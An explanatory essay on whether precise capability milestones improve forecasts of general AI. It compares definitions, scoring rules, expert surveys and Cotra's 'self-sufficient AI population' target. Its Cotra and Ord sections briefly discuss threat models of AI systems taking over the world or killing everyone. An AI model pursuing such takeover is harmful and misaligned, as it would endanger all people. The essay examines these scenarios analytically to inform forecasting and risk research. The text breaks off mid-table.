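# Do Defined Capability Milestones Improve Forecasts of When General AI Will Arrive?

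## What the forecasts predict and what calibration means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work, but there is no agreed definition. Researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies publish dates for its arrival, and readers tend to compare those dates as if they all referred to the same event. For example, one person who predicts "AGI by 2030" may mean a system that passes a particular list of tests, while another means a machine that can do every job. A laboratory could check in an afternoon whether a system passes the tests, but a machine that can do every job might still be decades away.

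One remedy is to forecast capability milestones instead. A capability milestone is something an AI system can do, described precisely enough that observers could agree whether it has happened. An example is "an AI system has proved a theorem from this published list", rather than "AI is good at mathematics". It is unclear whether using milestones improves the forecasts. If much of the spread between published dates comes from wording, fixed milestones should shrink it. They might also make forecasts better calibrated, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, or they might only make the errors easier to see. Whether a series of milestones makes general AI less likely to arrive suddenly or unnoticed is a separate question.

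The wording began to matter in practice in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. Two weeks later, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* observed that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

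### The main targets

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). "Most" could mean most kinds of task, most jobs, or most of the wages that employers pay, and a system could meet the definition in one sense but not another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues point out the same ambiguity in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the research organization RAND, though they adopt a similar definition themselves.

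In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind plan for a system that performs at the "99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks". They are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Their definition excludes physical work such as an electrician's wiring, which OpenAI's definition includes because it is economically valuable.

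People who survey experts have mostly asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term that has had two meanings. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined it for a poll in 2012 and 2013 because they thought existing terms would tie the questionnaire to particular groups or opinions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined HLMI as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they did not know what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified "most", since a respondent could take it to mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

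The research group AI Impacts kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defined HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The earlier definition said "most" rather than "every" and required machines only to match a typical person, not to beat human workers on both quality and price. The researchers excluded only aspects of tasks for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

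The two versions are easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues use the every-task wording in their summary and the most-professions wording in later chapters, where they attribute it to the survey by Grace and colleagues. But the survey's median date of 2047 is for the every-task wording.

Grace and colleagues also asked other respondents about full automation of labor, which they said arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". They called an occupation fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast was 2116, almost seventy years after the median for HLMI, even though the two events seem nearly the same. An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or almost every one. The researchers say they do not know why the forecasts are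 so far apart.

Transformative AI is a different sort of target, because its definition concerns effects. The term comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2016 Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* introduced it for AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either the agricultural revolution or the industrial one. Since that leaves a good deal to judgment, a more detailed definition accompanied it, under which any one of the following would do:

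- AI that could perform, unaided, all the functions of human scientists in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs as of 2016, or over half of total wages, at roughly the cost of human labor;
- a technology built around AI itself, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

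The essay concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other. Its author meant the concept to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or HLMI, since a system with a few superhuman skills in important sciences could transform society while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered the concept's definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had often heard about a "4th industrial revolution" and took the comparison to the industrial revolution less seriously than intended.

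Other forecasters focus on the automation of AI research. They reason that AI which can do this research would speed up everything after it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely stopped using the word AGI and instead uses a series of narrower terms. It currently defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point where the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) places two milestones above this one, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes all human AI researchers obsolete, and the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, which is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

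These definitions are more exact than "AGI", but an outsider could not easily check them. No company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, so an observer would have to guess which it would choose. The group's 2025 model uses a version that is easier to measure, in which AI coders working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, must be as productive as the human coders would be without any AI. A company could in principle run that comparison, but it would have to take the AI away from its engineers long enough to get a result.

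### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasts also differ in which stage of an AI capability's development and use they predict. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: existence, deployment and societal transformation. A capability exists when some AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. It is deployed when businesses and consumers have it in widely used products or ordinary workflows. Societal transformation begins when it has measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labor markets, national security or relations between states.

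Sarma and colleagues note that computer scientists usually forecast when AI will have a capability, while economists usually forecast when it will transform the economy. A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" can therefore both be right. The system could appear in 2030, and employment could change fifteen years later, after companies have reorganized, resolved legal questions and built trust. There is precedent for such a lag, since productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI must repeat this, since companies can distribute software almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months) and capable AI might help with its own deployment.

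However, the two forecasts are compatible only if the economist accepts that the capability may well exist by 2030 and expects a long lag. An economist who expects a short lag and still says 2045 disagrees with the researcher about the technology, and more careful definitions won't resolve that. Sarma and colleagues find that such disagreement is common. They report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

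The targets also fall at different stages. HLMI and full automation of labor belong at the beginning, possibly before it. Grace and colleagues count full automation as reached when machines "could be built" to do every occupation, and they count a narrower task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in under a year. On that reading, full automation can be reached before any such system exists. The Automated Coder is a capability inside one company. Transformative AI spans more than one stage. Its short definition requires a transformation that historians would recognize, but a system could meet the jobs clause of the longer definition before any employer had used it. The two definitions could be met decades apart, so a forecast of "transformative AI by 2040" is ambiguous unless it states which one applies.

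### What a timeline number means

Even when the event is defined, a forecaster who accounts for uncertainty assigns a probability to its happening by each year, and perhaps some probability to its never happening. A statement such as "my timeline is 2035" summarizes those probabilities with a single year. That year is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It may instead be the mean or another percentile, and these can be far apart.

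Take an invented forecaster who gives the event a 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2035, 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, and puts the remaining 20% on "never". If the chance is spread evenly within each interval, starting from 2027, the same beliefs yield all of these years:

| Summary of the forecast | Year |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 2030 |
| Median, assuming that the event happens at some point | 2033 |
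| Median | 2035 |
| Mean, assuming that the event happens at some point | 2039 |
| 90th percentile | none |

The curve has no 90th percentile because it never rises above 80%. Any chance of "never", however small, also makes the mean arrival date infinite or undefined, so anyone who quotes a mean has to leave out the cases where general AI never arrives.

The probability of "never" also affects the summaries differently. If the forecaster raises it from 20% to 45% and scales down the other probabilities in proportion, the median moves from 2035 to about 2064. If the probability of "never" exceeds 50%, there is no median year. The mean stays at 2039 because it covers only the cases in which the event happens, and the relative probabilities of those cases have not changed. A reader who sees only the mean therefore cannot tell how likely the forecaster thinks the event is to happen.

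Müller and Bostrom asked each expert for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late answers can raise a mean far above the median. The means and medians also exclude respondents who ticked "never", who made up 4.1% of the total at the 50% mark and 16.5% at the 90% mark. Counting their answers as later than any date could only have moved the medians later.

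Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then averaged the curves. A gamma distribution puts all its probability on finite dates, so this method cannot represent a respondent's belief that the event may never happen.

A single forecaster's probability distribution is often lopsided too. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put the 10th percentile for the Automated Coder in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile, while the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median. Reporting his forecast as "2032" is accurate but omits how uncertain it is and how far it extends into later decades.

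Many timelines are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to the HLMI question to assume that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project says it now assumes in its forecasts that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Anyone who expects a war or a regulatory pause should predict a later date than either forecast gives, even if they agree with everything else in it.

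### Calibration and how to score it

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose someone names ten AI milestones for the coming year and gives each a 70% chance. If seven happen, the forecaster was well calibrated at that level. If four happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all ten happen, the forecaster was too cautious.

The standard measure of accuracy goes back to a paper on weather forecasting, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The version in common use, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, takes each forecast probability *p* and each outcome *x*, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and averages the squared differences over all *n* forecasts:

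Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²

Lower scores are better. In the example, each milestone that is reached adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each one that is not adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. If seven of the ten milestones are reached, the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. If four are reached, it is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who gave 100% to the seven milestones that happened and 0% to the other three would be no better calibrated than the one who said 70% for all ten, but would score a perfect 0. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated and still give people very little information about which milestones to expect.

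Scoring a forecast requires deciding whether each *x* is 1 or 0. Forecasters settle this in advance with resolution criteria, the written rules for declaring a question answered yes or no. Good criteria specify the test, the passing mark, the deadline and who decides doubtful cases. The term "AGI" alone specifies none of these. Suppose someone once gave a 70% chance to AGI before December 2026. The score for that forecast depends on the judge, even though the state of the technology is the same. If Brockman is the judge, AGI has arrived and the squared error is 0.09. If the judge is Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, AGI has not arrived and the error is 0.49, because Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason far better from far less reading.

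Written criteria would fix that problem, but one outcome would still be almost no evidence of calibration, which is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives 70% to AGI by 2035 under flawless criteria and it arrives in time, that result is consistent with the forecaster's 70% forecasts coming true 70% of the time or only 40% of the time. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Even that one result won't be available until AGI arrives or 2035 passes. Adding questions about 2030 and 2040 does not help much, because a single arrival date settles all of them.

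Ten forecasts are a small sample for judging calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of ten events a 70% chance will see exactly seven happen only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. These figures assume the outcomes are independent, which AI milestones seldom are. A year of unusually fast progress brings many of them forward together, so ten related milestones provide less information about calibration than ten unrelated ones.

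Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of nearer milestones can reduce this shortage because they resolve while people can still learn from the results. But the resulting track record covers only nearer milestones, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

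## How a precise target could improve a forecast, and how it could fail to

Forecasters can build a track record on nearby milestones long before general AI arrives. A precise target helps because everyone has the same event in mind, judges make fewer mistakes about whether it happened, and forecasters can learn from the results. Invented numbers can illustrate the size of each benefit. The main objection is that reaching a milestone is not the same as general AI arriving, so someone could forecast the milestones very well and still forecast general AI badly.

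### One question with two meanings

Suppose someone asks a forecaster how likely AGI is by 2030. The forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of a system that passes a demanding list of tests and a 20% chance of a machine that can do every job. The forecaster isn't sure which one the question means, so they average the two and answer 45%. If the two estimates are well calibrated, 45% is 25 points too low for passing the tests and 25 points too high for doing every job.

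Over many such questions, a forecaster who answered 70% and 20% would expect Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.16, which average 0.185. Answering 45% to both because of the ambiguity adds 0.25² = 0.0625 to each score and raises the average to 0.2475. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the ambiguity removes almost all the benefit of knowing something about both events.

If the judge is equally likely to apply either definition, the blended answer of 45% is the correct probability that the judge will say yes. But it is then partly a forecast of which definition the judge will apply, so a reader with one definition in mind will get the wrong probability from it.

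Ambiguity also distorts comparisons between people's forecasts. If half the respondents to a survey think of the tests and half think of the jobs, their answers will cluster around 70% and 20% even if they agree completely about AI. A fixed definition would remove that spread. It could also reveal hidden disagreement, because two people who both answer 45% to the vague question may mean different events and expect very different futures. Better wording should therefore narrow the range of published dates but not eliminate it.

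### Judges who get the outcome wrong

Even when forecasters agree on what a question means, someone has to decide whether the event happened. Suppose judges misclassify a share *e* of all outcomes, and are as likely to miss an event that happened as to record one that didn't. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at probability *p* will then appear in the record as happening at this rate:

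recorded rate = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

The first term covers events that happened and that the judges recognized, and the second covers events that the judges counted even though they did not happen. With *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, the recorded rate is 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The judges' errors alone make the forecaster look overconfident by 16 points.

Errors can also favor one outcome. A lenient judge might recognize every real success but also declare success in a fifth of the cases where there was none. Such leniency is plausible for AGI, since a company that sells AI has reasons to announce success early. The table gives the recorded rates for a perfectly calibrated forecaster under both kinds of judge.

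| Forecast | Recorded rate, 20% errors in both directions | Recorded rate, lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 28% |
| 30% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 62% | 76% |
| 90% | 74% | 92% |

When a judge errs in both directions, every recorded rate moves toward 50%, so the forecaster seems too confident at both ends of the scale. A lenient judge makes the forecaster seem to underestimate AI, especially on events they thought unlikely.

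Forecasters who learn from scores containing such errors will also learn to hedge on events they had already judged correctly. A calibrated forecaster who says 90% should expect a Brier score of 0.09. With errors in both directions, the expected score becomes 0.218, and a forecaster who had said 74% would get a better score, 0.192. Written resolution criteria reduce *e*, but not to zero, because any set of rules may leave out a case that later arises.

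### Learning from resolved questions

Forecasters can correct their mistakes only after questions resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to events that happen 70% of the time. After ten resolved questions, a typical result is seven successes instead of the expected nine. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of overconfidence. After thirty questions, a typical result is 21 successes instead of 27, and a calibrated forecaster would do that badly only about once in 500 tries. These figures assume independent outcomes, and if the milestones are related, overconfidence would take longer to detect. Still, a panel that asks thirty questions a year about near milestones might discover its overconfidence within a few years, without waiting for a question about AGI to resolve.

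In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) found that experts considered this kind of check important. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the ideas in it. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings. The experts gave the highest average importance, 4.62 out of 5, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress using historical data or near-term results.

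In the research agenda they built on these ratings, Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that timelines for radically transformative AI are probably less valuable because they predict "abstract, poorly defined notions", such as HLMI. This is their own judgment, which the experts did not vote on. They also suggest that vague targets may explain why most earlier AI forecasts did poorly. As a counterexample, they cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in their 1995 textbook plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line and correctly predicted that a program would surpass the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

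The chess forecast is weaker evidence that precision helps than it first appears. Russell and Norvig had a well-defined target, but they also had thirty years of ratings on a single scale, and the trend happened to continue. A forecaster with an equally precise target but no such data might have done no better than the people who predicted machine intelligence in general. Nobody has comparable ratings for every ability that general AI would need.

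### From the milestone to general AI

Chess also illustrates the main weakness of milestones. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in the predicted year, but general AI did not follow. Anyone who had treated the match as a sign that general AI was close would have been wrong, even if they had forecast the date of the win correctly.

The law of total probability separates these two judgments. Let *T* be the target, for example HLMI by 2035, and let *M* be a milestone, for example an AI system that completes month-long software projects by 2030. Then:

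P(*T*) = P(*T* | *M*) P(*M*) + P(*T* | not *M*) P(not *M*)

Here P(*T* | *M*) is the probability of the target if the milestone is reached, and P(*T* | not *M*) is the probability of the target if it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives the milestone an 80% chance, and gives the target a 50% chance if the milestone is reached and 10% if it isn't. The forecast for HLMI is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42.

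Suppose everyone trusts the 80% because this forecaster has an excellent record on milestones. That record provides no evidence about the 50%. A second forecaster could agree on everything except that figure, put it at 90%, and arrive at 74% for HLMI, while a third could put it at 20% and arrive at 18%. Despite disagreeing about HLMI, all three would get identical scores on the milestone, however long they kept forecasting it.

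Reaching the milestone would not settle much either, since it would move the original forecaster only from 42% to 50%. Missing it would move the forecaster much further, to 10%, but there is only a 20% chance of that. On average, knowing the outcome in 2030 lowers the forecaster's expected Brier score for HLMI only from 0.244 to 0.218. For the forecaster who says 90%, the same knowledge lowers it from 0.192 to 0.09. The value of a milestone therefore depends on how strongly it is linked to the target, and scores on the milestone do not test a forecaster's judgment of that link.

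Sometimes the link between a milestone and general AI is partly a matter of logic. If general AI requires a certain ability, it can't be more probable than that ability. If an achievement would by itself amount to general AI, then general AI is at least as probable as that achievement. Most proposed milestones are neither necessary nor sufficient for general AI, so forecasters have to estimate the link from experience or theory.

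In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to choose milestones. They asked experts to produce simplified networks of forecasting questions that would be informative about a larger question, and tried this on the debate about AI risk. The method should help weed out questions that are easy to score but hardly matter, though experts still have to judge how much one event would change the probability of another.

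Forecasters can also arrange milestones in a series and estimate the probability of each one given that AI systems have reached the one before. They can then test every estimate before general AI arrives, except the one for the step from the final milestone to general AI. For example, if they expect AI to automate research within two years after it automates coding, they can check that forecast when the two years are up.

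The link between a milestone and general AI can also weaken after the milestone is published. When a test becomes a goal, developers may train for it, which makes a high score weaker evidence of other abilities. The researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to require reasoning about unfamiliar patterns, so that memorization would help little. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the harder version, ARC-AGI-2. They consider it unclear whether such scores reflect better abstract reasoning or increasingly sophisticated ways of handling this kind of puzzle. A forecaster who had chosen 85% on ARC-AGI-2 as a milestone would have a clear result but still not know how much to change their forecast of general AI.

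### Rigor and relevance

The milestones that are easiest to score are often those with the weakest links to general AI. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and several co-authors, calls this problem the "Rigor-Relevance Trade-offs". The most important questions about catastrophic risk may take decades to resolve, and the answers could come too late to be useful. Tetlock and his co-authors recommend combining easily resolved questions of doubtful relevance with clearly relevant ones that are hard to resolve. They also argue from earlier forecasting tournaments that the most useful participants will probably be people who update their beliefs well over short periods, rather than people with a grand view of the distant future. *Professor Philip Tetlock’s research on improving judgments of existential risk* (Goth, Clare and Ruhl, 2022) lists early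 warning indicators among the things the proposed tournaments would focus on.

Mixing easy and hard questions makes sense if the easy ones improve forecasts on the hard ones. They could help identify good forecasters, if skill carries over from short-term questions to long-term ones. They could also provide early evidence about the larger event, depending on how the milestone is linked to the target. Neither is certain, so adding more easy questions may not improve the hard forecasts.

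Gruetzemacher and colleagues give more weight to rigor. They endorse criteria that the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed in 2018, under which a good target is well defined, can be evaluated objectively and unambiguously, is likely in the near term, and indicates something useful to decision makers. HLMI fails the first two, and on most forecasts it also fails the third. They concede that such targets are very hard to create. They add that experts might produce targets that are easy to evaluate but useless to decision makers, and they suggest asking policymakers which past questions would have helped them.

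In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) defends a vaguer target, comparing AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers who see the cloud from below can sensibly plan for it by packing ropes for the poor visibility, even though it has no sharp edge. Once the mist starts to thicken around them, they can't say exactly when they entered it. Ord thinks the term "AGI" was similarly useful while AGI was distant, but has become less useful now that people can reasonably argue about whether it is here.

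He therefore forecasts a later threshold, at which AI changes civilization dramatically. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that has made half of people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. His median date is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to a hundred years after he wrote.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that these examples are vague and very different from one another. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, just as they have about AGI. The commenter urged Ord to look for "measurable and uncontroversial" milestones, since otherwise his new threshold would also become less useful as it came closer.

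Ord replied that his examples were vague and could happen at different times, but that he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know when work on AI risk has to take effect, for example when researchers will need to know how to give AI systems the right goals. He could instead forecast the year in which AI will be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and his essay reproduces three forecasters' answers to that question. But he would then also have to forecast how that year relates to the deadline he cares about, which is the term P(*T* | *M*) in the formula.

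Ord is right that the measurable question is not automatically the best one to forecast, but his reply is a weaker reason to leave it out. Anyone who forecasts the vague threshold directly also has to judge how it relates to measurable abilities, but doesn't state that judgment. If Ord published a date for remote jobs and the gap he expects between that date and transformative AI, readers could check the date against what happens and argue about the gap. With only a date for transformative AI, they can do neither until people agree on whether it has arrived.

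Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Broad Timelines* disagreed about how far apart his three examples would arrive. One wanted a separate probability distribution for each and found it plausible that AI capable of taking over would come years after the other two. Another thought they would come almost together because, by then, a huge number of AI systems would be doing conceptual work on AI algorithms more than a hundred times as fast as people do now. That commenter argued that ten years' worth of human research, followed by up to a month of retraining, would be enough to produce AI far beyond human ability. At that speed the research would take about five weeks, so the whole gap would be little more than two months.

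The 50% figure made the condition look more exact than it was. A third commenter asked what "50% of people" meant. It could mean the world's population, the global labor force (about 45% of the population), or only workers in rich countries. It was also unclear whether a laid-off office worker counted as unemployable if they could return to their parents' village and work in a shop. Someone suggested using the official definition of unemployment, but the questioner pointed out that most people leave the labor force by retiring, so an aging society would produce many permanently jobless people without any AI.

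### The last item on the list

Forecasters can make a broad target checkable by replacing it with a list of conditions, as the forecasting platform Metaculus does for AGI. The event then happens only when AI systems have met all the conditions, so the forecast can depend almost entirely on one that is unusually difficult or that nobody has much reason to work on.

Suppose a list has four conditions and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of being met by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If they depend on the same progress, so that all succeed or fail together, it is 80%. Suppose the list also has a fifth condition with a 30% chance, perhaps an obscure test that no company wants to spend money on. The chance of meeting all five can't exceed 30%, and it falls to 12% if they are independent. A reader who sees "12% chance of AGI by 2030"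 might conclude that the forecaster expects slow progress, although most of the doubt comes from one test.

Percentages cause a similar problem. In his reply to the commenter, Ord observed that a forecast about 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on how hard the final 1% are to automate. Perhaps 1% of those jobs will stay with people because the law requires a responsible human or because clients want a personal relationship. That would delay the milestone without affecting anything he wanted to know.

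However, Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that exceeds human performance in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the remaining 20%. If only legal formalities remain, general AI has arrived for most purposes, but it could still be far off if the system can't yet learn a new job over several months. Someone has to judge which case applies, because the percentage alone doesn't show it.

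HLMI is the extreme case because it covers every task. Many of the consequences people hope for or fear could occur while a few tasks still can't be automated. A person planning for those consequences may care less about when the last task is automated than about the order in which more important abilities will appear and how far apart. A list can also include too little. An author who includes only abilities that are easy to test may leave out the ones that are hard to measure, and AI systems could then complete the list well before general AI exists.

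### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, proposed a target that is vivid and closely tied to the risk she studies, but would be hard to test. She was responding to a dispute about Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released six weeks earlier. The writer Dean Ball had said the model was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because it still could not do some useful cognitive work that people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine. But she did not find the argument very interesting, since "AGI" was vague enough for people to keep lowering the standard.

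Her alternative is a completely self-sufficient AI population, which consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on. It is self-sufficient if the AI systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. By "indefinitely" she means until they approached hard physical limits.

Cotra explained in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the AI systems would have to use robots to repair and replace the machinery that keeps them running. They could make some extra copies of themselves by improving their software, but eventually they would need more hardware. That would mean mining quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, constructing buildings to hold them and finding new sources of power. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, deal with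 pollution from their own industry and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would require new scientific discoveries.

The milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. Companies might develop AI that could run a power station with robots but still leave the work to people. If those people died, the AI systems might not be able to build the robots in time. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as soon as they can, because automation would make production faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Someone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her substantively about the future, and she wants the forecast to show that disagreement, which a forecast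 of ability alone would hide.

Cotra chose this target because she studies whether AI could take over the world. AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves, so self-sufficiency is close to a necessary condition for a takeover that AI systems survive and humanity does not. The probability of such a takeover by a given date therefore can't be much higher than the probability of self-sufficiency by then. Few milestones are so strongly linked to the event that matters. The link is weaker for takeover in general because, as Cotra acknowledges, AI systems might control the world while still relying on people for physical work. She warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions.

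She thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find this forecast absurd, and she counts that in her target's favor. People can agree on a phrase such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" while imagining very different machines. That is harder when the question is whether machines could run the mines and power stations after everyone has died.

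In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra repeats that AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median is fifty years, and he puts a 10% or 20% chance on its never happening. These forecasts are far enough apart that even one result would be informative. If a self-sufficient AI population exists ten years from now, that result will have been more than five times as likely on Cotra's forecast as on Lee's. If none exists, the result will have been almost twice as likely on Lee's.

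The concrete target also helped them see where they disagreed. By Cotra's account, Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he thinks current humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands, break down too often and cost too much to repair. Even after someone builds a good prototype, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce the hundred million or billion robots that would be needed. Cotra thinks software holds the robots back more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing designs much more useful. If they had forecast "AGI by 2036" instead, they might have given similar answers and never discovered their disagreement about robots.

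They also named evidence that would change their minds within two or three years. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their abilities and, above all, their cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in their number as a sign that he was wrong. Cotra would move her date for the robot route later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. These are intermediate milestones with agreement on which way each would move a forecast, and most timeline forecasts include less than that. But neither said how large a change would matter or how far it would move their dates, so a third person could not yet score the milestones.

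Self-sufficiency is a poor forecasting target by the criteria that Gruetzemacher and colleagues endorse, because it is not likely in the near term and nobody can run the test that defines it. If the test happened by accident, no one would be left to score the forecasts. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots are common, but people still do scattered jobs throughout the supply chain. Observers would have to guess whether the AI systems could manage without those people, and they might disagree for years.

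Cotra and Lee discuss replacing the single threshold with the number of people needed to keep a given population of AI systems going. Cotra guesses that the current number is tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole production process, count the people it depends on and track the number over time. The difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand would matter a great deal for her purposes, since a thousand could be coerced or could volunteer. Forecasters could estimate the probability that the number will fall to a given level by a given date, and some of those forecasts would resolve years before full self-sufficiency.

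Lee agrees that weaker versions of the milestone would come earlier. He thinks AI could direct a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those people. But he doubts that thousands of workers would ever be enough, because the remaining human tasks are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. He roughly estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people, about as many as Cotra thinks the AI systems need today. Someone would have to draw up the map that Cotra is asking for before we could tell who is closer.

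## Survey experiments that change the wording of the target

If a written definition is enough to fix what people are forecasting, two careful descriptions of nearly the same event should produce nearly the same date. AI Impacts has tested this in its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It randomly assigns respondents different versions of a question to measure how much the answers depend on the version.

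### Sample and random assignment

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. The earlier surveys drew on two venues and had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

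The people who answered may not represent the field. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If more of them had responded, the published forecast might have been somewhat earlier. But uneven response rates can't explain a difference between two versions of a question, because respondents were randomly assigned to one version or the other.

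AI Impacts asked some respondents about HLMI, which concerns every task, and others about full automation of labor, which concerns every occupation. In 2023 it collected 1,714 usable answers about HLMI and 774 about full automation.

The survey also varied the form of the answer. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone had happened. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would happen within certain periods, which for HLMI were ten, twenty and forty years (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Each respondent used the same form throughout.

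Either way, a respondent supplied three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues turned each set of three into a gamma curve *Fᵢ*(*t*), the probability that respondent *i* assigned to the milestone's happening within *t* years. Such a curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually passes near the three points but not exactly through them. The pooled forecast is the average of the curves:

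*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *Fᵢ*(*t*)

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

| Pooled forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
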